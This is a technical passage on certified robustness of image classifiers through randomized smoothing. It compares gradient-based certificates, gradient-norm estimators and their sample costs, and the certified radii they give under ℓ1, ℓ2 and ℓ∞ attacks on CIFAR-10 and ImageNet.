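The result applies to ℓ2 radii under Gaussian noise when only p and the gradient are known. Mohapatra and colleagues found larger gains for other ways of measuring the size of the attack. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) reports clearly tighter certificates from gradients for models that output a number.

More information about the base classifier could also help, even for ℓ2 radii. Suppose the winning class fills a column with a square cross-section, centred on x, with p = 0.8. The gradient is zero, as for the centred slab, but the failures lie in four directions, and each wall is 1.62σ from x. The true radius is 1.47σ. The gradient certificate gives 1.27σ, because the slab has the same p and s. The gap is much larger for the classifier that Cohen and colleagues constructed with p = 0.6, zero gradient and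 an infinite true radius, where the certificate gives 0.68σ.

The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma also works with measurements other than the gradient. Any average of f against a known function adds a term to the line λ₁ + λ₂z in the proof. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* uses this to add a second noise distribution. The smoothed classifier still uses the original noise to predict, but the certificate also uses how often f returns the winning class under the second noise. In one version, the second noise is the original noise with its longest vectors removed.

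This measurement provides information that the gradient doesn't. In high dimensions, the length of a noise vector depends almost entirely on the coordinates that a half-space or slab ignores, so these classifiers fail about equally often on short and long vectors. If f almost never fails on the shorter vectors, it can't be a half-space or a slab. Its failures must lie far out, so the certified radius grows.

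*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that, if f never fails on noise vectors below a certain length, the radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large input dimension d. The proof uses generalized Gaussian noise, which has more short vectors than ordinary Gaussian noise. For other choices of noise in this family, including ordinary Gaussian noise, the paper proves that no certification method can reach a radius that grows in proportion to √d, however much it measures. In practice, sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth obtained with the first kind of noise, but some of the gain remains.

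The table shows certified accuracy for base classifiers trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25 and generalized Gaussian noise.

| Dataset and radius | Standard proof | With second noise distribution |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.75 | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet, radius 0.75 | 17.4% | 24.4% |

The paper says that gradients give smaller gains and need more samples, but the comparison is indirect. The gradient certificates apply only to ordinary Gaussian noise, and because no public code was available, the comparison uses curves copied from the plots of Mohapatra and colleagues. Their experiments used 200,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, compared with 100,000 for the second noise distribution. Despite these differences in method, the results show that the limit found by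 Levine and colleagues applies to the gradient, and that other measurements can exceed it.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, make this argument in general form for noise drawn uniformly from a ball. They prove that certificates from p alone don't account for the curvature of the decision boundary and that, for strongly curved boundaries, these certificates fall further short as the dimension grows. They also give a test for slack: if p rises when the ball of noise gets slightly larger, the certificate from p alone isn't the best possible for that input. In three CIFAR-10 models, p rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The test doesn't show how much larger the radii could be.

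Ettedgui and colleagues also prove that measurements under enough different noise distributions can approximate the true worst-case probability as closely as desired, but the number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension. They suggest that fewer may be enough when something is already known about the classifier's decision boundary.

### Several classes

So far, the certificate has required the winning class to keep more than half of the votes. As with the standard certificate, bounding the rival classes separately can give a larger radius. Levine and colleagues get an upper bound for a rival class by applying their theorem to the event that f does not return that class. The prediction cannot change as long as the winner's lower bound stays above every rival's upper bound.

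The standard certificate only requires checking the runner-up class. At any given distance, a rival's upper bound depends only on its probability, so the most likely rival always has the highest bound. When the bound also uses the gradient norm, checking the runner-up is no longer enough, because a less likely class with a larger gradient norm can have a higher bound.

For example, suppose the runner-up has a probability of 0.15 with zero gradient, and a third class has a probability of 0.12 with the largest possible gradient. After a shift of 0.5σ, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.20, but the third class's can be as high as 0.25. A certificate that checked only the runner-up could therefore be wrong.

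A certificate that checks every rival class is valid, but Levine and colleagues don't claim it is tight. Each bound assumes the worst case for one class, and a single base classifier may not be able to produce all of them at once. The certificate also needs a gradient estimate for every class. They say this may not be feasible, since estimating even one gradient norm can take a lot of computation.

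## Estimating the gradient norm from hard labels

The slab certificate assumes that p and the scaled gradient norm s are known, but in practice a certifier has to estimate both from noisy copies of the input. Counting votes over 100,000 copies gives p to within half a percentage point, whatever the size of the image. The gradient is harder to estimate because it has one component for every colour value in the image. That means 3,072 components on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on ImageNet, where classifiers usually receive images cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. Levine et al. and Mohapatra et al. found different ways to estimate the gradient's norm without estimating its components, and their methods need very different numbers of copies.

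### Why the certificate needs an upper bound

An estimate of s that is too low produces a radius that is too large. For example, a half-space classifier with p = 0.8 has a true s of 0.280, and its label changes at a distance of 0.842σ. If sampling error led the certifier to use 0.140 instead, it would report a radius of 1.01σ. An estimate that is too high only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

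A valid certificate therefore needs an upper confidence bound on s, which s exceeds with probability at most η, the part of the failure probability α set aside for the gradient. Levine and colleagues write in one sentence that it is only necessary to "lower bound" the gradient norm, but this is a slip, since their Theorem 2 gives the upper bound.

### Why the obvious estimates fail

Back-propagation, the usual way to compute a neural network's gradient, applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, but it doesn't give a useful gradient with hard labels.

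Back-propagation also fails for a base classifier that outputs a smooth score, unless the score changes slowly. Levine and colleagues give an example in which one component of the gradient is 2N on a fraction 1/(2N) of the noisy copies and zero on the rest, so its average is 1. All N sampled copies miss the steep region about 61% of the time, which makes the estimate 0 and can make the certified radius too large.

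The number of copies must therefore grow at least in proportion to the steepest slope of the base classifier. Computing that slope exactly is NP-hard for general networks, and known upper bounds are typically very large. One could train a network whose slope is small by construction, but such a network can be certified without smoothing.

The gradient identity requires only the average of εf(x+ε), not derivatives. Bounding each component of this average separately and combining the bounds gives a loose result, because the errors of all d components add up in the squared length, and each bound must hold with failure probability η/d for all of them to hold together with failure probability η.

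Even if the true gradient is zero, the average of N noisy vectors has nonzero length, which adds about pd/N to the estimate of s². With p = 0.8 and 100,000 copies, this accumulated error is 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet, while the largest possible s² at this p is 0.078.

Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that a useful approximation of the whole gradient would take 10 billion copies per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. They do not state what accuracy these figures would give, but both are far more than the usual 100,000. But the ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length.

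### The pair estimator

Write β for the average E[εf(x+ε)], which equals σ²∇p. Its length is σs. Now draw two independent noise vectors, ε and ε′, and write f and f′ for the base classifier's outputs on the two copies. Because the draws are independent, the average of the dot product is the dot product of the averages:

E[ (εf)·(ε′f′) ] = β·β = σ²s².

Levine and colleagues therefore split N copies into n = N/2 separate pairs. A pair contributes ε·ε′ if both copies received the winning class, and 0 otherwise. The mean contribution estimates σ²s² without the upward bias of the squared average.

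To turn the mean into a confidence bound, the proof limits how often the mean can fall far below the true value. It does this in the standard way, by bounding the average of exp(λV), where V is the contribution of one pair and λ is a free parameter.

1. For one coordinate, the product of two independent normal numbers satisfies E[exp(λεᵢε′ᵢ)] = 1/√(1−λ²σ⁴), which is at most exp(λ²σ⁴) when λ is small enough.
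2. The d coordinates are independent, so the bound for the whole dot product is exp(dλ²σ⁴).
3. The base classifier sets some of the dot products to zero, in a way that may depend on the noise. The proof writes the centred contribution as a sum of two parts that each obey the bound from step 2. Combining them with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality weakens the bound to exp(4dλ²σ⁴).
4. Choosing the best λ for n pairs shows that the mean falls short of the true value by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/(16dσ⁴)).

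Setting this probability equal to η gives the error margin

t = 4σ²√( d ln(1/η) / n ).

Dividing by σ² shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, s² is at most the measured mean divided by σ², plus 4√(d ln(1/η)/n).

The dot product of two random vectors in d dimensions has a typical size of σ²√d. On CIFAR-10 this is 55σ², while the quantity to be measured is at most 0.078σ² at p = 0.8. Averaging n pairs reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so n has to grow in proportion to d.

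The constant in the proved margin is larger than necessary. If we treat the mean as normally distributed, estimating s² to within 0.02 on CIFAR-10 takes about 47 million pairs, compared with the 850 million that the proved margin requires. Both numbers are too large for routine use, and a sharper proof would not change how the number of pairs grows with d.

### The two-average estimator

Mohapatra and colleagues changed two things. They replaced εf by z = ε(f − 1/2), and they multiplied two averages instead of averaging products.

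Subtracting 1/2 from f reduces the noise without changing the average, since ε averages to zero. The vector z is ε/2 when the base classifier returns the winning class and −ε/2 otherwise, so its variance is about σ²/4 in each coordinate. The variance of εf is about pσ², or 0.8σ² at p = 0.8.

Let X be the average of z over n₁ copies and Y the average over another n₂ copies. Their dot product X·Y estimates σ²s², as the mean over pairs does. It equals the average of all n₁n₂ dot products between a vector from one group and a vector from the other. With 200,000 copies split evenly, the two-average estimator uses 10 billion dot products, while the pair estimator uses 100,000. When the gradient is zero, the errors of these dot products are uncorrelated, so the noise averages out as if they were independent. The computation needs only two running sums.

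X·Y scales better because its noise is proportional to √d/N, while the noise of the pair estimator is proportional to √(d/N). N therefore needs to grow only like √d rather than d. In a footnote, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that X·Y is tighter than their estimator.

The proof has three parts. Theorem 4 states that z − β is sub-Gaussian with parameter

k = σ²( 1/4 + 3/√(8πe) ) ≈ 0.613σ².

This means that its tails along any direction are no heavier than those of a normal random variable with variance k. The 1/4 is the variance of a noise vector multiplied by 1/2. The other term accounts for not knowing the base classifier f. The proof finds this term by using the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma again, this time to construct the f that gives the heaviest tails.

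Next, write X = β + a and Y = β + b, where a and b are the sampling errors. Then

X·Y = |β|² + β·(a+b) + a·b.

The term a·b is a dot product of two random vectors, so it carries the factor √d. Except with probability η/2, its size in the harmful direction is at most

t = k√( √2 d ln(2/η) / (n₁n₂) ).

The term β·(a+b) involves only the errors along β, so it does not depend on d. It has its own allowance of η/2.

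Finally, Theorem 5 combines the two bounds into a quadratic inequality for |β|, whose solution is

σs = |β| ≤ √(X·Y + t) / ( √(1+e²) − e ), with e² = k(n₁+n₂) ln(2/η) / ( 2n₁n₂(X·Y + t) ).

The preprint's table of estimators presents the result as a bound on the gradient norm |∇p|, but X and Y estimate σ²∇p, so the bound is on σ²|∇p|. At σ = 0.25, using the formula as printed would understate the gradient norm by a factor of 16 and make the certificate invalid.

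The proof for a·b replaces an exponential with an average over an auxiliary normal vector, but gives this vector half the variance that the step requires. Correcting this makes t about 19% larger. The practical effect is small because the formula already assumes a variance of 0.613σ² per coordinate, while the actual variance is at most σ²/4. The calculations below use the formula as published.

### How many copies each estimator needs

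Suppose we want to estimate s² to within 0.02 with η = 0.001. This margin is about a quarter of the maximum value of s² at p = 0.8. For the pair estimator, the margin 4√(d ln(1/η)/n) equals 0.02 when n = 40,000 × d × 6.91. For the two-average estimator with equal groups, the margin t/σ² equals 1.226√(√2 d × 7.60)/N. The table shows the results, with running times based on the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for a 2018 graphics card.

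| | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair estimator | 850 million pairs | 42 billion pairs |
| Time per image | 3 days | 2.9 years |
| Two-average estimator, leading term | 11,000 copies | 78,000 copies |
| Time per image | 2 seconds | 86 seconds |

An ImageNet input has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 input, so the pair estimator needs 49 times as many copies and the two-average estimator needs 7 times as many.

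The figures for the two-average estimator leave out the term β·(a+b). This term is zero when the gradient is zero and adds about 0.008 to the error on CIFAR-10 when s = 0.14, so it does not change the comparison.

The pair estimator also needs very many samples before its bound is useful. The largest s² for any classifier is 0.159, at p = 1/2. With η = 0.0005, the margin exceeds this value until N reaches about 30 million on CIFAR-10 and about 1.4 billion on ImageNet. With fewer samples, the bound cannot exclude any classifier, even if the true gradient is zero.

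### The smallest gradient norm that sampling can certify

The two-average estimator has a floor as well. Even if the true gradient is zero and X·Y equals its expected value of zero, the bound on s is above zero because t remains. On CIFAR-10, with the 200,000 copies that Mohapatra and colleagues used, t/σ² is 0.0011 and e is 0.20, so the bound is √0.0011/0.816, or about 0.041. On ImageNet, with their 1.25 million copies, it is 0.038.

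The largest possible s is also 0.041 at p = 0.983, and it decreases as p increases. Above p ≈ 0.98, the measured bound therefore allows a half-space, and the gradient does not increase the standard radius.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of copies, with η = 0.001. For each dataset, it gives the bound on s when the true gradient is zero and the value of p above which this bound no longer excludes a half-space.

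| Copies | CIFAR-10: bound on s | CIFAR-10: useful up to p | ImageNet: bound on s | ImageNet: useful up to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.43 | never |
| 100,000 | 0.058 | 0.975 | 0.135 | 0.93 |
| 200,000 | 0.041 | 0.98 | 0.095 | 0.955 |
| 1,250,000 | 0.016 | 0.994 | 0.038 | 0.985 |

The floor falls in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many copies. To show that s is below half its maximum at p = 0.99, the certifier needs about 1.9 million copies on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on ImageNet, which would take three hours per image on the 2018 card. The tighter bound on s would increase the radius by about 0.1σ.

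At moderate p, the floor reduces the certified radius only slightly. At p = 0.8 with a true gradient of zero, bounding the gradient norm by 0.041 gives a radius of 1.18σ, compared with 1.27σ for an exactly known gradient and 0.84σ for the standard certificate. The estimator keeps about four fifths of the possible gain, so sampling error alone cannot explain why Mohapatra and colleagues saw only marginal ℓ2 gains on CIFAR-10. Few of their images seem to have combined a moderate p with a small gradient.

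At high p, subtracting 1/2 is part of the problem. Subtracting a constant c close to p would leave the expected value of ε(f − c) unchanged and reduce its variance to about p(1−p)σ² per coordinate. At p = 0.99, the variance would be about 0.01σ² instead of 0.25σ², which would make X·Y 25 times less noisy. Theorem 4 covers only c = 1/2, so a certificate using a different c would need a new proof, and the tails may not shrink as much as the variance.

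### Splitting the failure probability

A gradient certificate fails if either the bound on p or the bound on s is wrong. To keep the total failure probability at α, the certifier has to divide it between the two bounds, and Levine and colleagues give each α/2. Both estimates can use the same noisy copies, because the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, even if the bounds are not independent.

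The division makes the bound on p slightly lower than in the standard certificate. When N is small, d is large or p is close to 1, the bound on s is too loose to exclude a half-space, so nothing offsets this reduction and the reported radius is smaller than the standard one.

Halving α from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces the standard radius only slightly at the usual sample sizes. If 80,000 of 100,000 copies succeed, the radius falls by about 0.001σ. If all 100,000 succeed, it falls from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. With only 1,000 copies, all successful, it falls from 2.46σ to 2.43σ. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, similarly found on CIFAR-10 that the loss from splitting α between the winning class and the runner-up matters for small samples but fades for large ones.

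Computing both certificates at the full α and reporting the larger radius would not avoid the loss, since the failure probabilities would again add up. But α need not be split evenly. The gradient bound depends on η only through a logarithm, so it loosens only slightly when the gradient gets a small share. On CIFAR-10, giving the gradient a tenth of α instead of half raises the floor on s by about 5%. The certifier could also skip the gradient if nearly all of the 100 copies that select the label agree. Those copies are separate from the ones used in the bounds, so this decision does not affect the guarantee.

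### Tests on small digit images

The pair estimator scales badly with dimension, so Levine and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels (d = 49). They certified 1,000 test images with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, using between 10⁵ and 10⁸ noisy copies per image. For each image, they compared the gradient certificate with a standard certificate from the same number of copies. They drew separate noise for each certificate, which adds some random variation to the comparison, mostly at 10⁵ copies.

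On images with 49 pixels, they saw no significant gains until N = 10⁷, a hundred times the usual number of samples. The formula for the margin explains this. The table shows the calculation for η = 0.0005 and an image with p = 0.8 and a true gradient of zero, the most favourable case at that p. The radii are calculated as if p were known exactly.

| Copies | Margin in s² | Bound on s | Certified radius |
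|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.84σ (standard) |
| 10⁶ | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.84σ (standard) |
| 10⁷ | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.95σ |
| 10⁸ | 0.011 | 0.10 | 1.07σ |
| exact gradient | 0 | 0 | 1.27σ |

With 10⁵ copies, the margin exceeds the largest s² that any classifier can have. With 10⁶, the estimate can help only images with p below about 0.73. Even with 10⁸, the certificate gains little more than half of what it would gain from an exact gradient.

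The gains were mostly on images with small certified radii. For images with large radii, the extra estimation error sometimes reduced the certificate, typically by less than 1%. With less noise (σ = 0.12), the gradient had a smaller effect because p is then higher for more images. More noise (σ = 0.5) increased the effect but lowered accuracy.

Levine and colleagues reduced the dimension further, to d = 10. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the images vary most, and classified each digit from its strongest components. The gradient certificate then had a small positive effect at N = 10⁶. The margin in s² is 0.049 at this dimension, which is between the table's values for 10⁶ and 10⁷ copies.

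These tests show the limits of the pair estimator more than those of the certificate. Theorem 5 doesn't directly cover 49 dimensions at this failure probability, because its formula for t requires η to be at least 2e^(−d/16), which for η = 0.0005 means at least 133 dimensions. But the lemma behind it gives a margin of 4k ln(2/η)/√(n₁n₂) for smaller d. With 10⁵ copies of a 7 × 7 image and a true gradient of zero, this margin leads to a bound on s below 0.04. The two-average estimator could therefore have certified about 1.18σ at p = 0.8 with 10⁵ copies, more than the pair estimator achieves with 10⁸.

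### What more copies cost

On real images, Mohapatra and colleagues noticed that the gradient improved certified accuracy mostly at small radii, and they suspected that wide confidence intervals were one cause. To test this, they kept the values measured with 1.25 million copies and recomputed the intervals as if they had used between 200,000 and 6.4 million. With radii measured in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values), more copies extended the gains to larger radii, but not to the largest ones. This is consistent with the floor on s, which excludes inputs with p close to 1.

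Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) consider even the standard number of copies to require too much computation. In *RRISE*, they calculate that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each would take more than 1,500 hours on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. At 1.25 million copies, the same calculation gives about 19,000 hours.

A certifier can use fewer noisy copies by stopping early when the result is clear or by giving easy inputs a smaller budget. Park and colleagues tested two such methods from 2024 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 copies, and the methods used 5,883 and 7,281 on average. Both still certify from counted votes, so they keep the usual kind of guarantee.

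Accepting a weaker guarantee can save more computation. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p from the clean image in one pass. They then subtract a safety margin, set on separate calibration images so that the reduced prediction exceeds p on no more than a chosen share of inputs. On four image datasets, the share of inputs that this method classified correctly and certified at any radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from 10,000 noisy copies. But the main tests allowed a failure probability of 0.25, compared with the usual 0.001. The guarantee also applies only to random inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it can fail if that distribution changes.

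*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes a similar trade. On ImageNet at radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5, standard smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.1% of inputs, and their one-pass test certified 56.1%. When they ran the full procedure only on inputs that the one-pass test rejected, they certified 72.4% with an average of 779 passes. Both versions limit the average rate of wrong approvals over many inputs to 5%, but they don't protect each input separately.

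Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the noisy passes by replacing the network's inner layers with a linear approximation around the clean image. They then sample from the approximate distribution of the outputs under noise. This cuts the computation needed for certification by almost a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a linear approximation is accurate only for small noise, and at σ = 0.25 a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 has length 14, far larger than any certified radius. Whether the certificate is valid therefore depends on how good the approximation is, whereas the standard procedure assumes nothing about the network.

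All of these methods estimate p with fewer passes, and none of them estimates the gradient. They would have few passes to spare for it. With 10,000 copies, the two-average estimator can exclude a half-space on CIFAR-10 only for p below 0.89. On ImageNet, it needs about 11,400 copies to exclude a half-space at any p, while the procedure of Zargarbashi and colleagues uses 2,000.

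## Certified regions that use the gradient's direction, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The ℓ2 radius of the slab certificate uses only the length of the gradient, because an attacker who can move in any direction will move directly against the gradient. In every other direction, p falls more slowly at first. Mohapatra and colleagues used this to certify a region around x that extends further in some directions than in others. The larger region helps when the attacker can move only in certain directions, for example by changing a single colour channel.

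### A bound that depends on the angle

For a shift of length σr, let a be the component of the scaled gradient along the shift, which is negative when p falls in that direction, and let b be the length of the perpendicular component. Then a² + b² = s².

The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the worst-case classifier here too, but the noise now needs two coordinates: z along the shift and y along the rest of the gradient. The straight line from the slab proof becomes a plane, and the winning class fills the points where

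exp(rz) ≤ λ₀ + λ₁z + λ₂y.

For a fixed z, this holds whenever y exceeds some threshold. A standard normal y does so with probability Φ(c(z)), where

c(z) = c₀ + c₁z − c₂exp(rz).

Theorem 3 of Mohapatra and colleagues finds the three constants from three conditions:

- E[Φ(c(z))] = p, the probability at x;
- E[z Φ(c(z))] = a, the slope along the shift;
- E[φ(c(z))] = b, the slope at right angles to it.

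The lowest possible probability after the shift is then E[Φ(c(z+r))], and the certified region contains every shift for which it exceeds 1/2. The conditions depend only on p, s and the angle between the shift and the gradient, so rotating the region about the gradient's axis leaves it unchanged.

With p = 0.8, s = 0.210 and a shift of 1.5σ at right angles to the gradient, the worst classifier assigns the winning class to a bowl-shaped region that opens in the direction of the gradient. The edge of the bowl passes 1.4σ below x and rises to the level of x about 1.6σ ahead, in the direction of the shift, and 1.8σ behind. As s approaches its maximum, the bowl flattens into a half-space.

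Proposition 1 states that the certified region is convex, so the straight line between any two certified points is also certified. In the proof, every worst-case classifier has a convex winning region. Smoothing a convex region with Gaussian noise gives a probability whose level sets are convex, and the certified region is the intersection of such sets.

By Proposition 2, the reach never grows as the shift turns away from the gradient. The worst classifier for one direction has a higher probability p on the side the gradient points to, so turning the shift away from the gradient lowers its p. For the worst classifier in the new direction, p is at least as low.

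The table shows how far the certified region extends in three directions for p = 0.8, computed by solving the equations numerically. The standard certificate gives 0.84σ in all three.

| s | Share of maximum | Against the gradient | At right angles | Along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.27σ | 1.27σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.210 | 75% | 0.92σ | 1.5σ | 2.0σ |
| 0.270 | 96% | 0.85σ | 2.0σ | 2.8σ |
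| 0.280 | 100% | 0.84σ | unlimited | unlimited |

A steeper gradient shortens the certified region in the first direction and lengthens it in the other two. The ℓ2 radius is the shortest distance the region extends in any direction, so only a small gradient increases it, even though the whole region grows without limit as s approaches its maximum.

In directions perpendicular to the gradient, the certified distance is at least as large as it would be if the gradient were zero. The slope of p in such a direction is zero, and this constraint alone makes the centred slab the worst case. Knowing the slope of p in another direction can only rule out more classifiers.

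### Attacks that the ℓ2 norm does not describe

An attacker's changes can be limited in ways other than by Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all colour values, so it suits an attacker who makes large changes to a few values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so it suits an attacker who changes the whole image slightly. A subspace restriction allows changes only to certain parts of the input. For example, Mohapatra and colleagues tested ℓ2 changes to the red channel alone.

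The standard certificate is an ℓ2 ball, and the regions it certifies in other norms have to fit inside that ball. The largest ℓ1 ball that fits touches it at the corners, so the ℓ1 radius equals the ℓ2 radius. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits is a cube, whose corners are √d times further from the center than its faces, so the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. Here √d is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, the ℓ∞ radius is about one brightness step out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and a seventh of a step on ImageNet.

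When the base classifier is linear, the ball leaves out much of the region that can be certified. The classifier's boundary is flat, so s has its maximum value, and only one half-space matches both p and the gradient vector. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the certified region is then exactly this half-space. The certificate is therefore exact for every norm, whereas the standard certificate is exact only for ℓ2.

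The table gives the radii for σ = 0.25, p = 0.8 and the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. It compares a linear classifier that weights every value equally with one that uses a single value.

| Norm | Standard certificate | Gradient certificate, equal weights | Gradient certificate, one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ℓ1 | 0.21 | 11.7 | 0.21 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.21 |

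Using the gradient's direction increases only the ℓ1 radius when the gradient is spread over many values, and only the ℓ∞ radius when it is concentrated on one value.

### Which gradient norms each radius needs

For a general classifier, the two propositions reduce each radius to the certified region's reach in a single direction. The region is convex, so it contains an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball if it contains the ball's corners. Its reach shrinks as the angle to the gradient grows, so only the corner at the widest angle matters. For an ℓ1 ball, whose corners lie on the coordinate axes, that corner changes only the colour value with the largest gradient component. For an ℓ∞ ball, it changes every colour value by the same amount, each against the sign of its gradient component.

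| Attack | Steepest scaled slope | Upper bound needed on |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | s | ℓ2 norm of the gradient |
| ℓ1 | σ × largest component | ℓ∞ norm of the gradient |
| ℓ∞ | σ × sum of absolute components / √d | ℓ1 norm of the gradient |
| ℓ2 in one channel | σ × length of the channel's part | ℓ2 norm of that part |

The last three rows also need a lower bound on the gradient's full length, because a steep slope at right angles to the attack enlarges the radius. Mohapatra and colleagues get this bound from the same product of two averages by subtracting the error margin t instead of adding it. With 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and a true s of 0.210, the published formula gives a lower bound of about 0.20. The failure probability must then cover three bounds instead of two.

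In Corollary 3.3, they solve for the Euclidean distance R to the worst corner of the cube and call it the ℓ∞ radius, but the ℓ∞ distance to that corner is R/√d. For the linear classifier with equal weights, the printed formula would give a radius about 55 times too large on CIFAR-10. They do divide by √d when they discuss the estimators.

### Why ℓ1 radii gain and ℓ∞ radii stall

In high dimensions, an ℓ1 attack is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient spreads evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, its largest component is only s/55. The ℓ1 radius is then close to the certified distance perpendicular to the gradient. That distance is at least the zero-gradient radius, which is 0.68σ instead of the standard 0.25σ at p = 0.6, and 1.27σ instead of 0.84σ at p = 0.8. The ℓ1 radius nearly reaches these values for any image whose gradient has no dominant component, whereas the ℓ2 radius reaches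 them only for the rare image whose gradient vanishes.

The largest component is also cheap to estimate. Each component of the averaged noise vectors has a small error, and a bound on the largest must hold for all of them in both directions, which makes 2d conditions. The error margin grows only with the square root of ln(2d):

σ √( 2 × 0.613 × ln(2d/η) / N ).

The preprint's table of estimators omits a factor of σ², as does its formula for the ℓ2 norm. With η = 0.0005, the scaled margin is 0.010 for 200,000 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and 0.0045 for 1.25 million on ImageNet. Random error also raises the largest measured component, by about 0.004 on CIFAR-10. A bound of 0.014 on the slope lowers the radius at p = 0.8 only from 1.27σ to about 1.24σ.

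For an ℓ∞ attack, both the geometry and the sampling are worse than for an ℓ1 attack. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube with 2^d corners, while the ℓ1 ball has only 2d, and the attacker can choose the corner whose signs match those of the gradient's components. If the components are roughly normally distributed, the slope towards this corner is about 80% of s. Even for a half-space, where the gain is largest, the radius then grows by only a quarter.

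The bound on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient has to hold for all 2^d sign patterns, so the term ln(2d) in the margin becomes d ln 2 and the number of copies grows in proportion to d. The table shows the smallest slope that the certifier could establish if the true gradient were zero. This slope includes the error margin and the upward bias of the measured norm.

| Dataset and copies | ℓ1 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
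|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200,000 | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, 1,250,000 | 0.006 | 0.46 |

No smoothed classifier can have a scaled slope above 0.399, so 1.25 million noisy copies of an image give no useful information about ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. Reaching the CIFAR-10 figure of 0.037 would take about 200 million copies per image, or two and a half days on the 2018 graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used.

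The red channel lies between these cases. It contains a third of the colour values, and if it also accounts for a third of the gradient's squared length, the slope along the worst red shift is 0.58s. For a half-space, the radius then grows by a factor of √3, or 73%. For p = 0.8 and s = 0.210, using only the slope along the shift gives a radius of at least 1.04σ, compared with 0.92σ for unrestricted ℓ2 changes. The ℓ2 estimator also improves slightly, because the channel has a third of the dimensions.

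### The experiments on real images

Mohapatra and colleagues reused the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained in 2019, so any gain comes from the certificate rather than better training. The noise levels were 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. The gradient certificate and the standard one both used a failure probability of 0.001 and the same number of noisy copies, with 200,000 per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported, this takes 30 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 23 minutes on ImageNet. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues also used 4 million copies, which takes ten minutes per image at the same speed.

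They published the results as curves of certified accuracy against radius, without tables, and described them as follows.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | marginal gain | marginal gain |
| ℓ2, red channel only | significant gain | significant gain |
| ℓ1 | significant gain | significant gain |
| ℓ∞ | small gain with 4 million copies | not tested |

At each radius, the CIFAR-10 curves show the best result over all four noise levels. The ImageNet curves show each noise level separately, and for any one network most of the gain was at small radii. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* describes the ℓ2 gains as especially small on ImageNet.

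The ℓ∞ gain is small, but changing the noise in the standard certificate could not have produced it. Earlier work had shown that Gaussian noise gives the best ℓ∞ radius when a certificate uses only label probabilities. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proved that, with current techniques and label probabilities alone, this radius must shrink like 1/√d for the classifier to keep useful accuracy.

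When Mohapatra and colleagues recomputed their intervals for up to 6.4 million noisy copies, the ℓ1 gains still did not reach the largest radii because of the margin of error on the largest gradient component. With 200,000 copies on ImageNet, the bound on the slope can no longer rule out a half-space once the standard radius passes about 2.5σ. With 6.4 million copies, this limit rises only to about 3.1σ. They drew 1.25 million copies, so the curves for larger numbers are forecasts and not valid certificates.

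### Uniform noise for ℓ1 attacks

Mohapatra and colleagues point out that their ℓ1 results were much better than the standard certificate's but still below the best at the time, which came from uniform noise. Uniform noise changes each colour value by a random amount between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. A shift with ℓ1 norm R moves at most a fraction R/(2λ) of the cube outside its original position, so p falls by at most that fraction. The certified ℓ1 radius is therefore 2λ(p − 1/2), and computing it doesn't require the gradient.

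*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* reported these certified accuracies for uniform noise:

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 59% | 51% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
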